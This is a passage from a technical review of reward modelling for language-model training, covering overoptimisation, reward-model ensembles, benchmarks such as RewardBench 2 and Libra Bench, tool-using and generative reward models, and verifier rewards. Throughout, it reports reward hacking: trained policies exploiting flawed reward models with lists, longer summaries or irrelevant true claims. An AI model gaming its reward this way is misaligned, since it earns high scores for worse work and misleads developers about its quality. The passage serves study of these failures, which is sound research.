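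Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the data covering only a small part of the space of possible responses. In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives them equal probability. The dataset contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss depends only on the probability of A relative to B, so a policy that writes each of them half the time has the same loss as one that writes C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, even though C never appears in the data. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, the trained networks did shift probability away from both responses in the pair and towards some that they had never trained on.

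Later work has widely reported the effect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the rise and fall as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

### Retraining the reward model

One remedy is the one that Anthropic used in 2022: collect new comparisons from the improved policy, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, the gains from the rounds add up to

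d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round sum to d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested iterated RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025). In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth round it stayed positive. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

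Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's version often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. This is a problem for Gao's estimate, in which every round builds on the last, though this test used small models.

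### Reward model ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and use them together, so that a response has to do well with all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

- The mean of the five scores.
- The lowest of the five scores.
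- The mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which penalises disagreement.

Suppose the five models give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another response 1.5. The first has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, because one model overrates it. But its lowest score is 1, and with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, while the second response scores 1.5 on both measures. Both cautious rules therefore choose the second response.

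The setup followed Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some experiments, random errors in 25% of the labels. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles reached a final gold reward about 30% higher than a single proxy's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and a KL penalty weight of 0.01 removed the rest. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gains. Ensembles also helped when the proxies were larger or had more data.

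Results on human preference data were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained language model with reward models whose language models were pre-trained separately. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But two reward models from different pre-training runs gave their highest scores to different responses, out of 16, more than half the time.

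Reward models with the same pre-training also tended to overrate the same responses, so Anthropic's two-model test may have understated the problem.

The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same if a model adds any constant to all its scores for a prompt, so the lowest of five scores could come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues first fixed this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

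Ensembles worked better when their members were pre-trained separately. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's 90% of the time with separately pre-trained ensembles, 87.3% with ensembles that shared pre-training, and 85.3% with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores eventually fell in many runs, most often with a single reward model and least often with separately pre-trained ensembles. Evaluation by a language model that had not trained on the same preference data showed more of this decline than the larger reward model's scores did. Any gold model closely related to its proxies could likewise understate the decline.

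All members of the ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Policies trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied more of the original text. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make factual errors.

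Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models, or taking the lowest, cannot correct errors that all the models share. Disagreement within the ensemble is a good signal of uncertainty about responses near the training data. As optimisation moves the policy further from that data, all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then wrongly suggests that the scores are reliable.

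## RewardBench 2: testing on maths, facts and exact instructions

The overoptimisation experiments mostly measured quality with another reward model, which may share the proxy's errors. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to test more directly whether a reward model can pick out the correct response. It has 1,865 prompts across six domains. In every domain except ties, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

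| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 475 | It contains factual errors |
| Exact instructions | 160 | It breaks a precise rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the wrong answer |
| Safety | 450 | It goes along with a request that it should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | It falls outside a set of equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow |

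About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so one exact-instruction prompt counts about three times as much as one focus prompt.

### Deciding which response is correct

For maths, the team sampled five solutions from each of several strong models and treated the most common answer as correct. A small language model then compared each solution with that answer. Solutions to real users' questions differ in rounding, units and format, which makes both steps unreliable, so the researchers also checked every item by hand. One item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response says that it is acute and scalene. All three incorrect responses call it obtuse, and two state that 80° is greater than 90°.

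Some of the incorrect responses to factual prompts are ordinary model errors, and others contain subtle mistakes that the team told a model to insert. The ordinary errors were harder for reward models to detect. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. The team only spot-checked the rest, so the labels could still be wrong where both models made the same mistake. In one incorrect response, to a prompt about the differences between Test and one-day cricket, the minimum for each Test team is given as four innings, when the maximum is two.

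For exact instructions, the team added a rule to each prompt and used a short program to check whether each response obeyed it. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The correct response does this, while one incorrect response gives the same Greek etymology but puts all its emoji after the last sentence. All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so that they are of similar quality apart from whether they obey the rule. The team also dropped rules that made the writing much worse, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

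### Scores by domain

The published table includes scalar reward models and general language models prompted as judges. A judge either picks the best of the four responses or rates each one from 1 to 10, and Malik and colleagues reported whichever method worked better for each judge.

| Model | Average | Facts | Exact instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
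| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8 billion parameters (scalar) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters (scalar) | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The Skywork model, trained on pairs curated by both people and language models, has the highest average score. It almost always picks the answer that stays on topic, but it picks the wrong answer on a third of the exact-instruction prompts and more than a fifth of the maths prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can work through a problem before choosing, scores 12 points higher on maths and 9 points lower on facts. Its 4-point deficit on exact instructions could be chance, because with only 160 prompts a score near 66% has a standard error of about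 3.7 points.

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models. On maths, the choice of language model mattered most. The best reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6, slightly above the 69.9 of one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On facts, the preference data mattered more. Reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 75.4 after training on one dataset and 62.5 after training on another. The second dataset was much better for focus (92.3 against 76.2).

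In results from 2026, judges with good instructions score higher. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a reusable guide for each domain on how to compare responses and what to prioritise. They based each guide on 100 of the benchmark's prompts and tested it on the rest, leaving out ties, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge.

| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Facts | Exact instructions | Maths |
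|---|---|---|---|
| Without a guide | 69.1 | 45.0 | 70.7 |
| With a guide | 84.4 | 76.1 | 84.7 |

Only 60 exact-instruction prompts and 83 maths prompts remained for testing, so these scores are less precise than those in the published table. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge a written evaluation procedure and reference materials to consult as needed. The judge's six-domain average rose from 81.1 to 85.0, just above the 84.1 of the much smaller Skywork model. Small judges still do poorly on exact instructions. In *VERA* (2026), judges built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored between 31 and 35, not far above guessing.

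### Why a response that breaks a rule can score high

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of inflation without the letter u. A clear, otherwise correct 150-word answer fails if it contains "because" even once. To reject it, a scalar reward model has to find the rule in the prompt, detect the single violation, and give it more weight than all the answer's strengths.

Noticing a "u" is hard because language models read tokens rather than letters. The model must have learned which tokens contain a "u", and it must carry the information that one appeared to the last token, where it computes the score.

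The model must also penalise the violation heavily enough. Most preference pairs differ in general quality, and few depend on a rule like this one, so training provides little reason to learn a large penalty. Suppose the answer that follows the rule scores 1.0, and the other three would score 1.4, 0.9 and 0.8 without a penalty. If the model subtracts 0.3 for breaking the rule, the first of those three still wins with 1.1, and the model fails the item despite ranking the other two correctly. Following the rule can also make an answer clumsier, since the rule excludes "but", "you", "about" and "would".

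When Malik and colleagues moved from 8 to 70 billion parameters with the same Llama family and training data, the facts score rose from 74.3 to 81.3 and maths from 61.7 to 69.9, but exact instructions fell from 44.4 to 41.9. A scalar model can still learn to do better on exact instructions, since Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 66.3 on them.

That skill does not carry over well to more complicated instructions. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each, some of them set earlier in the conversation or in the developer's standing instructions. Human annotators or programs checked every response against every constraint. One response counted as better than another only if it met all the constraints that the other met and at least one more. The researchers measured how well each model's ranking of the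 responses matched these preferences, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The Skywork model scored 0.133, the best result for any dedicated reward model, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513.

Part of the difficulty is finding the constraints in a long prompt. When Wen and colleagues gave the judges a checklist and asked about each constraint separately, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose to 0.572 and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.288 to 0.395. The best judge with a checklist, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. Its main remaining weakness was overlooking violations.

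### Not knowing, not checking, or preferring a style

RewardBench 2 counts all wrong choices the same way, though they can have different causes. A reward model that picks the false cricket answer may not have learned how many innings a Test match has. It may have learned this but fail to apply it to a claim halfway through a long response. Or it may detect the error and still score the response higher for its layout or fluency.

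Maths scores depend heavily on the underlying language model, which suggests that missing ability is a large part of the problem there. On facts, the same Llama model scored very differently after training on two different datasets, which suggests that the reward model often has relevant knowledge but gives it too little weight. On exact instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 31 points when given a written guide, with no change to its weights, so it was able to check the rules but often didn't.

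However, a judge can also learn the benchmark's conventions from a guide based on its examples. In exact instructions, the response that obeys the rule always wins, even if a reader might prefer a better answer that breaks it slightly. A judge that learns this will score higher without getting better at spotting violations. The same guides raised DeepSeek's safety score from 68.0 to 96.4, perhaps largely because the model learned when the benchmark expects a refusal.

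Differences in style between language models are probably not the main reason reward models make errors on facts. Malik and colleagues compared sets of four responses from a single model with sets that mixed several models, and reward models' scores on the two kinds of set correlated above 0.85. However, reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did.

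### Libra Bench: is this answer right?

A developer training on problems that have no answer key needs a judge that can decide whether a single response is correct, which is harder than choosing the best of four. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) built Libra Bench to test whether models can do this. They had five reasoning models attempt 204 hard problems many times, drawn from a standard maths collection and the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American competition. They checked the results against the known answers and kept 3,740 responses, half of them correct, so guessing scores 50%. They removed the models' long trial-and-error reasoning and showed the judges only the final write-up.

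| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma, 27 billion parameters (scalar) | 55.1% |
| AceMath, 72 billion parameters (scalar, for maths) | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (judge without extended reasoning) | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (judge with extended reasoning) | 78.8% |
| Libra-RM, 32 billion parameters (reasoning judge trained on maths) | 81.7% |

The older Skywork model in this table scored 70.5% on RewardBench 2's maths prompts, where guessing gives 25%, but it barely beats chance on Libra Bench. Some of the drop comes from harder problems and more convincing wrong solutions. The format also puts scalar models at a disadvantage, because their scores are not reliably comparable across prompts. Zhou and colleagues had to use one cut-off for all problems, and even the cut-off that gave each model its best result cannot correct for this.

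Extended reasoning helped most with recognising correct solutions. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 91% of them, compared with 69% for GPT-4.1. But it also accepted 33% of the wrong ones, slightly more than GPT-4.1. Libra-RM, which Zhou and colleagues trained with rewards for correct verdicts, accepted 25% of the wrong solutions. A policy trained against any of these judges could still be rewarded for many wrong solutions.

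### Does a benchmark score predict results in use?

Malik and colleagues measured the 0.87 correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results on responses from a fairly weak policy, which they chose deliberately. Stronger policies answered so many questions correctly that the reward models had little to choose between, so the correlation would probably be lower for them. The facts domain was the best predictor overall, and the maths domain predicted results on maths and code especially well. Scores on focus and ties predicted results less well, since none of the tasks tested those skills directly.

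The link to reinforcement learning results depends much more on the setup. The table shows four of the reward models that the team used to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model derived from Llama. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
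| Tulu, one dataset | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, two datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct, two datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last two reward models used the same training data and settings. The one built from Llama Instruct did better on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but PPO with it barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from their own policy's model, instead of using the published reward model directly.

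Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) found an even weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the gain from training against it. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each and measured the gains with a separate reward model. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Their explanation is that some errors matter far more than others during training. In a simplified model, reinforcement learning pushes a response's probability up or down by an amount proportional to

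π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the current probability of the response. If two responses both score below the average, the policy moves away from both, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes don't matter much either.

Some reward model errors even help the policy learn. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.8) 20% of the time, and bad ones (reward −1) otherwise. The average reward is −0.62. The push on the excellent response is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the push on the mediocre one is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as strong. The policy can settle on the mediocre response and take a very long time to leave it. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 would prevent this. Shang and colleagues tried a version of accuracy that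 ignores errors involving only below-average responses. It usually predicted the gains better, but the correlation did not reach 0.4.

Libra Bench scores tracked policy performance after training more closely. Zhou and colleagues had seven reward models label sampled solutions as right or wrong, then trained two policies on the labels with DPO. More accurate reward models generally produced better policies. With Libra-RM's labels, one policy's score on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 39.2% to 43.3%, and the other's from 30.7% to 35.4%. The method may explain the closer link. The team sampled all the solutions before training, so the policy could not be trained on new ones that the reward model overrated.

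Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in how they reach their verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compares two generative reward models, which write an assessment before choosing a response. On pairs of responses from RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 50%, Qwen3-14B was right 87.9% of the time and RRM-32B 88.5%. Their scores were also close on two other benchmarks. Yet a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the quality of one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose.

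Lai and colleagues then checked whether models had sound reasons for their correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, or had, for example, preferred the right response only because it used bullet points. They judged the reasons unsound in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Gemini 3 Pro did best, at 1.7%, but it had written the reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them, so its figure is probably too low.

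## Themis: a reward model with a calculator, code and search

Suppose a user asks for 4,817 × 3,962 and a response gives 19,084,854. The correct product is 19,084,954. The wrong answer looks plausible because it has the right number of digits, is close to the rough estimate of 4,800 × 4,000 = 19.2 million, and ends in 4, as it should, because 7 × 2 = 14. A reader has to calculate the product to find the error.

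A person working on paper would write down four partial products (9,634, 289,020, 4,335,300 and 14,451,000) and add them up. A scalar reward model cannot write down intermediate results. It scores a response in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, each building only on the results of earlier ones, so the longest chain of steps it can carry out is the same for a two-digit sum as for a twenty-digit one. Larger models usually have more layers and can learn shortcuts, but a long enough calculation will exceed any fixed depth. A response that shows its working is easier to score because the model can check several short steps at the same time.

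A scalar reward model can also check facts only against information stored in its weights, so it can't confirm yesterday's weather, and it may never have learned an obscure date. More preference pairs help little, because a label records which response was preferred without identifying the factual error.

### How Themis reaches a score

People who label preference pairs can reach for a calculator or a search engine. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, gave a reward model the same option. Their model, Themis, is a version of the open language model Vicuna-7B that can call outside tools before it scores a response. For the multiplication above, it would go through five stages:

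1. **Thought:** Themis writes that the response depends on a multiplication, so it needs the calculator.
2. **Tool call:** It sends 4,817 × 3,962 to the calculator.
3. **Observation:** The calculator's result, 19,084,954, joins the text.
4. **Rationale:** Themis writes that the response gives a different figure and is therefore wrong.
5. **Score:** A final layer turns everything so far into one number, as in any scalar reward model.

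The first three stages can repeat if the response needs several checks. Themis has two kinds of last layer, one for writing text and one for producing the score, and it trains both with a combined loss:

L = L(ranking) + α [ Σ (L(tool call) + β L(observation)) + ω L(rationale) ]

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss on the two scores in a preference pair. The others are next-token losses that teach the model to write tool calls, observations and rationales, summed over all the tool calls for a response. Li and colleagues set α to 1. With α at 0, Themis would become a plain scalar reward model. β and ω are each 0 or 1 and switch the observation and rationale terms off or on. Accuracy on questions that need two tools fell from 99.3% to 73.5% without the observation term, and to 68.7% without the rationale term.

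The team built a dataset of 13,604 training pairs and 1,469 test pairs. The seven tools are a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Google search and Wikipedia search. An eighth group of questions needs the calendar and then the weather service. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for the calculator, translation and Wikipedia questions. StarCoder, a code-writing model, wrote the faulty programs, and the team altered correct answers to get wrong ones for the weather and calendar questions. The web search pairs came from an older dataset in which people had compared long answers. GPT-4 also wrote the example tool calls and rationales, and people ran the tools.

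### Reading the results

The table compares Themis with a plain scalar reward model built from the same Vicuna-7B. Both trained on all the tasks together.

| Task | Test pairs | Plain scalar model | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 154 | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Code | 189 | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Weather | 158 | 83.5% | 100.0% |
| Wikipedia search | 284 | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Translation | 300 | 33.7% | 90.9% |
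| Web search | 134 | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| All eight tasks | 1,469 | 75.6% | 93.3% |

Translation accounts for about two-thirds of the overall gain. Without it, the averages would be roughly 86% and 94%. The plain model's 33.7% on translation is strange, because a model that knew nothing about the languages would score about 50%, and this one had trained on 1,682 translation pairs of the same kind. Weak language skills alone wouldn't make it prefer the wrong answers, so something else must have contributed.

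The calculator result is weak evidence about arithmetic ability. Themis got only six more pairs right than the plain model. BERT-Large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, also scored 94.2%, and it is very unlikely to have been working through multi-step word problems. GPT-4's wrong answers probably had recognisable features. The team matched their punctuation, spacing and sentence structure to those of the right answers, but subtler patterns could remain. The arithmetic was also easy. In one wrong answer, a girl has 60 strawberries, gives away 24 and is left with 34. A model can learn to spot that error without being able to multiply four-digit numbers.

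The weather questions give the clearest sign of this problem. They concern particular cities on dates such as 19 June 2023, a few months after Vicuna's release, so the answers could not have been in the plain model's original training data, yet it scored 83.5%. It may have learned local conditions from the 476 training pairs, which used the same list of cities and dates, or learned to recognise altered answers, but neither would help with a new city or date.

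The code result is more convincing because the faulty programs are the ones that fail tests, and running a program is a direct way to detect that.

On web search, Themis judged ten fewer of the 134 test pairs correctly than the plain model. The researchers attribute the drop to mixing data from different sources, but with so few pairs, it could also be partly chance. When they trained separate models for each tool, Themis scored 76.1% and the plain model 65.1%. In a larger experiment with about 2,400 test pairs from the same source, Themis scored 69.5% and the plain model 66.7%. A modest gain makes sense because people comparing long answers care about more than whether a search engine confirms the facts.

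Themis relies on what the tools return. Li and colleagues took pairs that Themis had judged correctly and changed the tool results, for instance from "Sunny" to "Raining", so that the right answer became the wrong one. Its accuracy against the new correct answers was only slightly lower. This reliance also means that a faulty tool will produce a faulty score.

Li and colleagues also used Themis to train a policy with reinforcement learning, work they describe as preliminary. People compared answers to 200 prompts and preferred this policy to one trained with the plain reward model in all four areas tested.

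### Training judges to run code

More recent systems combine tools with stronger language models, and they usually write a verdict instead of computing a score from a final layer. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 a Python interpreter and asked it to choose between two responses. The first column of results averages five sets of pairs in which one response is correct, and the second covers instructions with precise constraints.

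| Qwen3-8B as judge | Correct answers | Exact instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 65.5% | 61.3% |
| With Python, no extra training | 65.7% | 52.5% |
| With Python, after reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 68.9% |

Access to the tool had no effect on the first group and hurt the second, so the judge had to learn how to use it. During training, a correct verdict earned a reward of 1 if the judge followed the required format and ran at most three pieces of code, all without errors. Other correct verdicts earned 0.1, and wrong ones earned 0. On chat and safety prompts, a correct verdict earned the full reward only if the judge ran no code, which taught it when the tool was unnecessary.

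Some of the improvement could come from the training rather than from Python. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with Python was more accurate than the text-only one on reasoning and exact instructions, but slightly worse on chat and safety.

One test item shows how code helps the judge. The prompt asks for a letter to a friend, entirely in capitals, with the letter O at least 40 times. The trained judge wrote a few lines of code that counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, and found lower-case letters in the second, so it chose the first. The original Qwen3-8B counted in text, got 23 and 20, decided that both responses had failed and chose the second.

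Python can't look up facts, however. On RewardBench 2, the trained judge scored 84.1 on maths, nine points above Claude Opus 4, but 64.8 on facts, 18 points below Opus 4.

Even in maths, tools explain only part of the advantage over scalar models. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that works forwards through a solution to check that each step follows from the last, then backwards to check that the final answer satisfies the conditions in the problem. It can run Python in both directions. The table shows how often different judges picked a correct solution from the same 128 candidates, on 500 competition problems.

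| Judge | Correct selections |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8 billion parameters (scalar) | 53.8% |
| INF-ORM, Llama, 70 billion parameters (scalar) | 55.4% |
| Two-way judge with Python, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 60.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, reasoning in text only | 72.4% |
| Two-way judge with Python, Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 79.0% |

The best judge beat the Skywork model by 25 points, but Qwen3 reasoning in text, without tools or special training, beat it by 19. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models are a fairer comparison, and they differ by 7 points. The researchers also report that a version of their judge without Python clearly beat the untrained model.

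Because of the extra checking, the two-way judge generated about 8,300 tokens and took 323 seconds per solution, compared with 2,600 tokens and 119 seconds for the untrained model. At that rate, the judge needs more than a million tokens per problem to choose among 128 solutions, while a scalar reward model generates none.

### Replacing the learned score with a verifier

When developers already know the right answer, they can use a verifier's result as the reward and don't need a reward model that can calculate.

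For maths, coding and logic, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model with rule-based rewards and used no neural reward model, whether for whole answers or single steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons. The company had observed that policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. The policy had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a program could check it. A compiler and test cases judged the code. During training with these rewards, an early version's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

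DeepSeek still used learned scores for general requests. It trained a scalar reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3. To limit length bias, the team kept the preferred and rejected responses at similar lengths overall. A second model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe, scored safety. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training against them risked reward hacking.

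That final stage raised the policy's Arena Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The learned score seems to have had a large effect in a short time, but DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the preference pairs using Arena Hard's own judging prompt, so part of the gain may reflect that benchmark's standards.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares several kinds of reward within one ByteDance system. Verifiers scored responses to tasks such as coding. A generative reward model scored the rest by comparing each response with a reference. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known answer. For tasks such as creative writing, a scalar Bradley–Terry model picked the best of several responses from the starting policy as the reference.

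| Source of the reward | How long test scores kept improving |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Throughout training |
| Generative model with a known answer | Until about step 2,800 |
| Scalar model, or generative model with a reference that the scalar model chose | Until about step 2,100 |

The rewards also applied to different tasks, which may explain some of the difference, since creative writing might stop improving earlier under any reward. But the team found direct evidence of exploitation. The generative model rated the policy's responses above the references on about 90% of newly collected prompts. When the researchers read those responses, they found that a substantial share were worse than the references and that the highest-scoring ones showed the most severe exploitation.

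The developers responded by training the policy on coding tasks first, then on coding and maths, and only later on the full mixture. This gave it more practice on tasks with reliable rewards before the weaker rewards started to do damage. Compared with the old procedure, the new order and a better selection of prompts together raised the larger policy's overall score from 49.7 to 50.8 on one test set and from 34.0 to 35.4 on a harder one.

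Developers normally decide by hand which reward suits which task. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent built on GPT-5 to choose the reward for each prompt. The agent can pick from a library of reward tools, download a specialised reward model or write a checking program. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained this way on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat improved its accuracy on grade-school maths from 60.5% to 73.6%. Training the same policy on Skywork's scalar model alone lowered accuracy to 11.3%.

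That collapse was probably less severe than it looks. The policy's score on harder competition maths only fell from 49.8% to 47.6%, so it could still do maths. It may have stopped giving its answers in the form that the grade-school test expects, which a scalar preference model would do little to enforce. The experiments are also noisy. A hand-written reward that directly checked the final number lowered the Llama policy's grade-school score to 42.4%, but raised a Qwen3 policy's from 32.0% to 95.3%.

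### Tasks that verifiers do not settle

Checking a response can be difficult even when the correct answer is known. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) tested automatic graders on an AI system's answers to 153 numerical data-analysis tasks. The system's output mixes code, figures and commentary, and a simple checker that took the last number as the answer rejected many correct results. Looking instead for the number near relevant keywords raised the strict grader's acceptance rate for correct answers by 60 percentage points. During reinforcement learning, mistakes like these would penalise a policy for correct answers.

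When the answer can take many forms, developers often go back to a learned model. The search agent in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) gets its rewards from four sources:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Maths, logic and science with one exact answer | Rule that compares the answers |
| Code | Test cases in a sandbox |
| Maths, logic and science with free-form answers | Learned model that judges whether the answer means the same as the reference |
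| Search | Scalar Bradley–Terry reward model |

A search agent has tools, but the quality of its final report is still a matter of judgment. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a language model as the judge for this task and describes the resulting reward as noisy. It also adds a rule that the agent can earn a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls. This discourages the agent from answering from memory, but it can still do so after two irrelevant searches.

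Rewarding verified facts by count has a similar weakness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines one reward that depends on how many claims in a response the evidence supports. Its relevance term contributes so little that a true statement earns about the same reward whether or not it answers the question. A policy can therefore raise its score by filling a biography with correct but irrelevant details. Search can confirm each detail, but judging whether it belongs in the answer is a separate task.

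Some evaluations give that judgment to a model that can also run checks. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, GPT-6 Sol reads the record of the agent's work, inspects and runs the code, and can open the finished application and take screenshots. It marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail and cites its evidence. This grader evaluates agents after training and does not supply a reward. If it did, it would have to do all this for every attempt the policy makes.

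## Reward models that write a critique before they score

Tools help a reward model, but Qwen3's results without tools suggest that much of the gain may come from letting the model write before it scores. A generative reward model makes another pass through the network for each token it writes before its verdict, and each pass can build on the earlier tokens, so a hard case can get more computation than a single pass allows.

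### DeepSeek-GRM: criteria, critique, score

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, which the company DeepSeek built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model reads a prompt and any number of responses, then writes:

1. Criteria for judging this particular prompt.
2. A critique of each response against those criteria.
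3. A whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response.

The quality of the criteria affects accuracy. An untrained Gemma 2 picked the better response in 59.1% of RewardBench's hard chat pairs, and in 64.0% when it wrote its own criteria first. Given criteria that had already led GPT-4o to the right verdict, it reached 68.0%. Selecting those criteria required knowing the answers in advance, so the last figure shows how much good criteria can help rather than what the model can do alone.

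Training had two stages. First, another DeepSeek model wrote three critiques for each example. The team kept the critiques that reached the right verdict, dropped examples where all three did because they were too easy, and fine-tuned Gemma on the rest along with about a million general instructions. The second stage was reinforcement learning with the reward model as the policy, which received +1 if it gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise.

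A scalar model gives a response the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative model can write different criteria and a different critique each time. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from several attempts, which is equivalent to averaging them. If one critique gives two responses 7 each, eight critiques might give them totals of 58 and 53 and break the tie. With random sampling, the model's average over four benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one critique to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32.

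Liu and colleagues raised the last figure to 72.8 by training a second model to predict which critiques were sound and using only the half it rated higher. This second model is a scalar reward model that scores critiques instead of responses.

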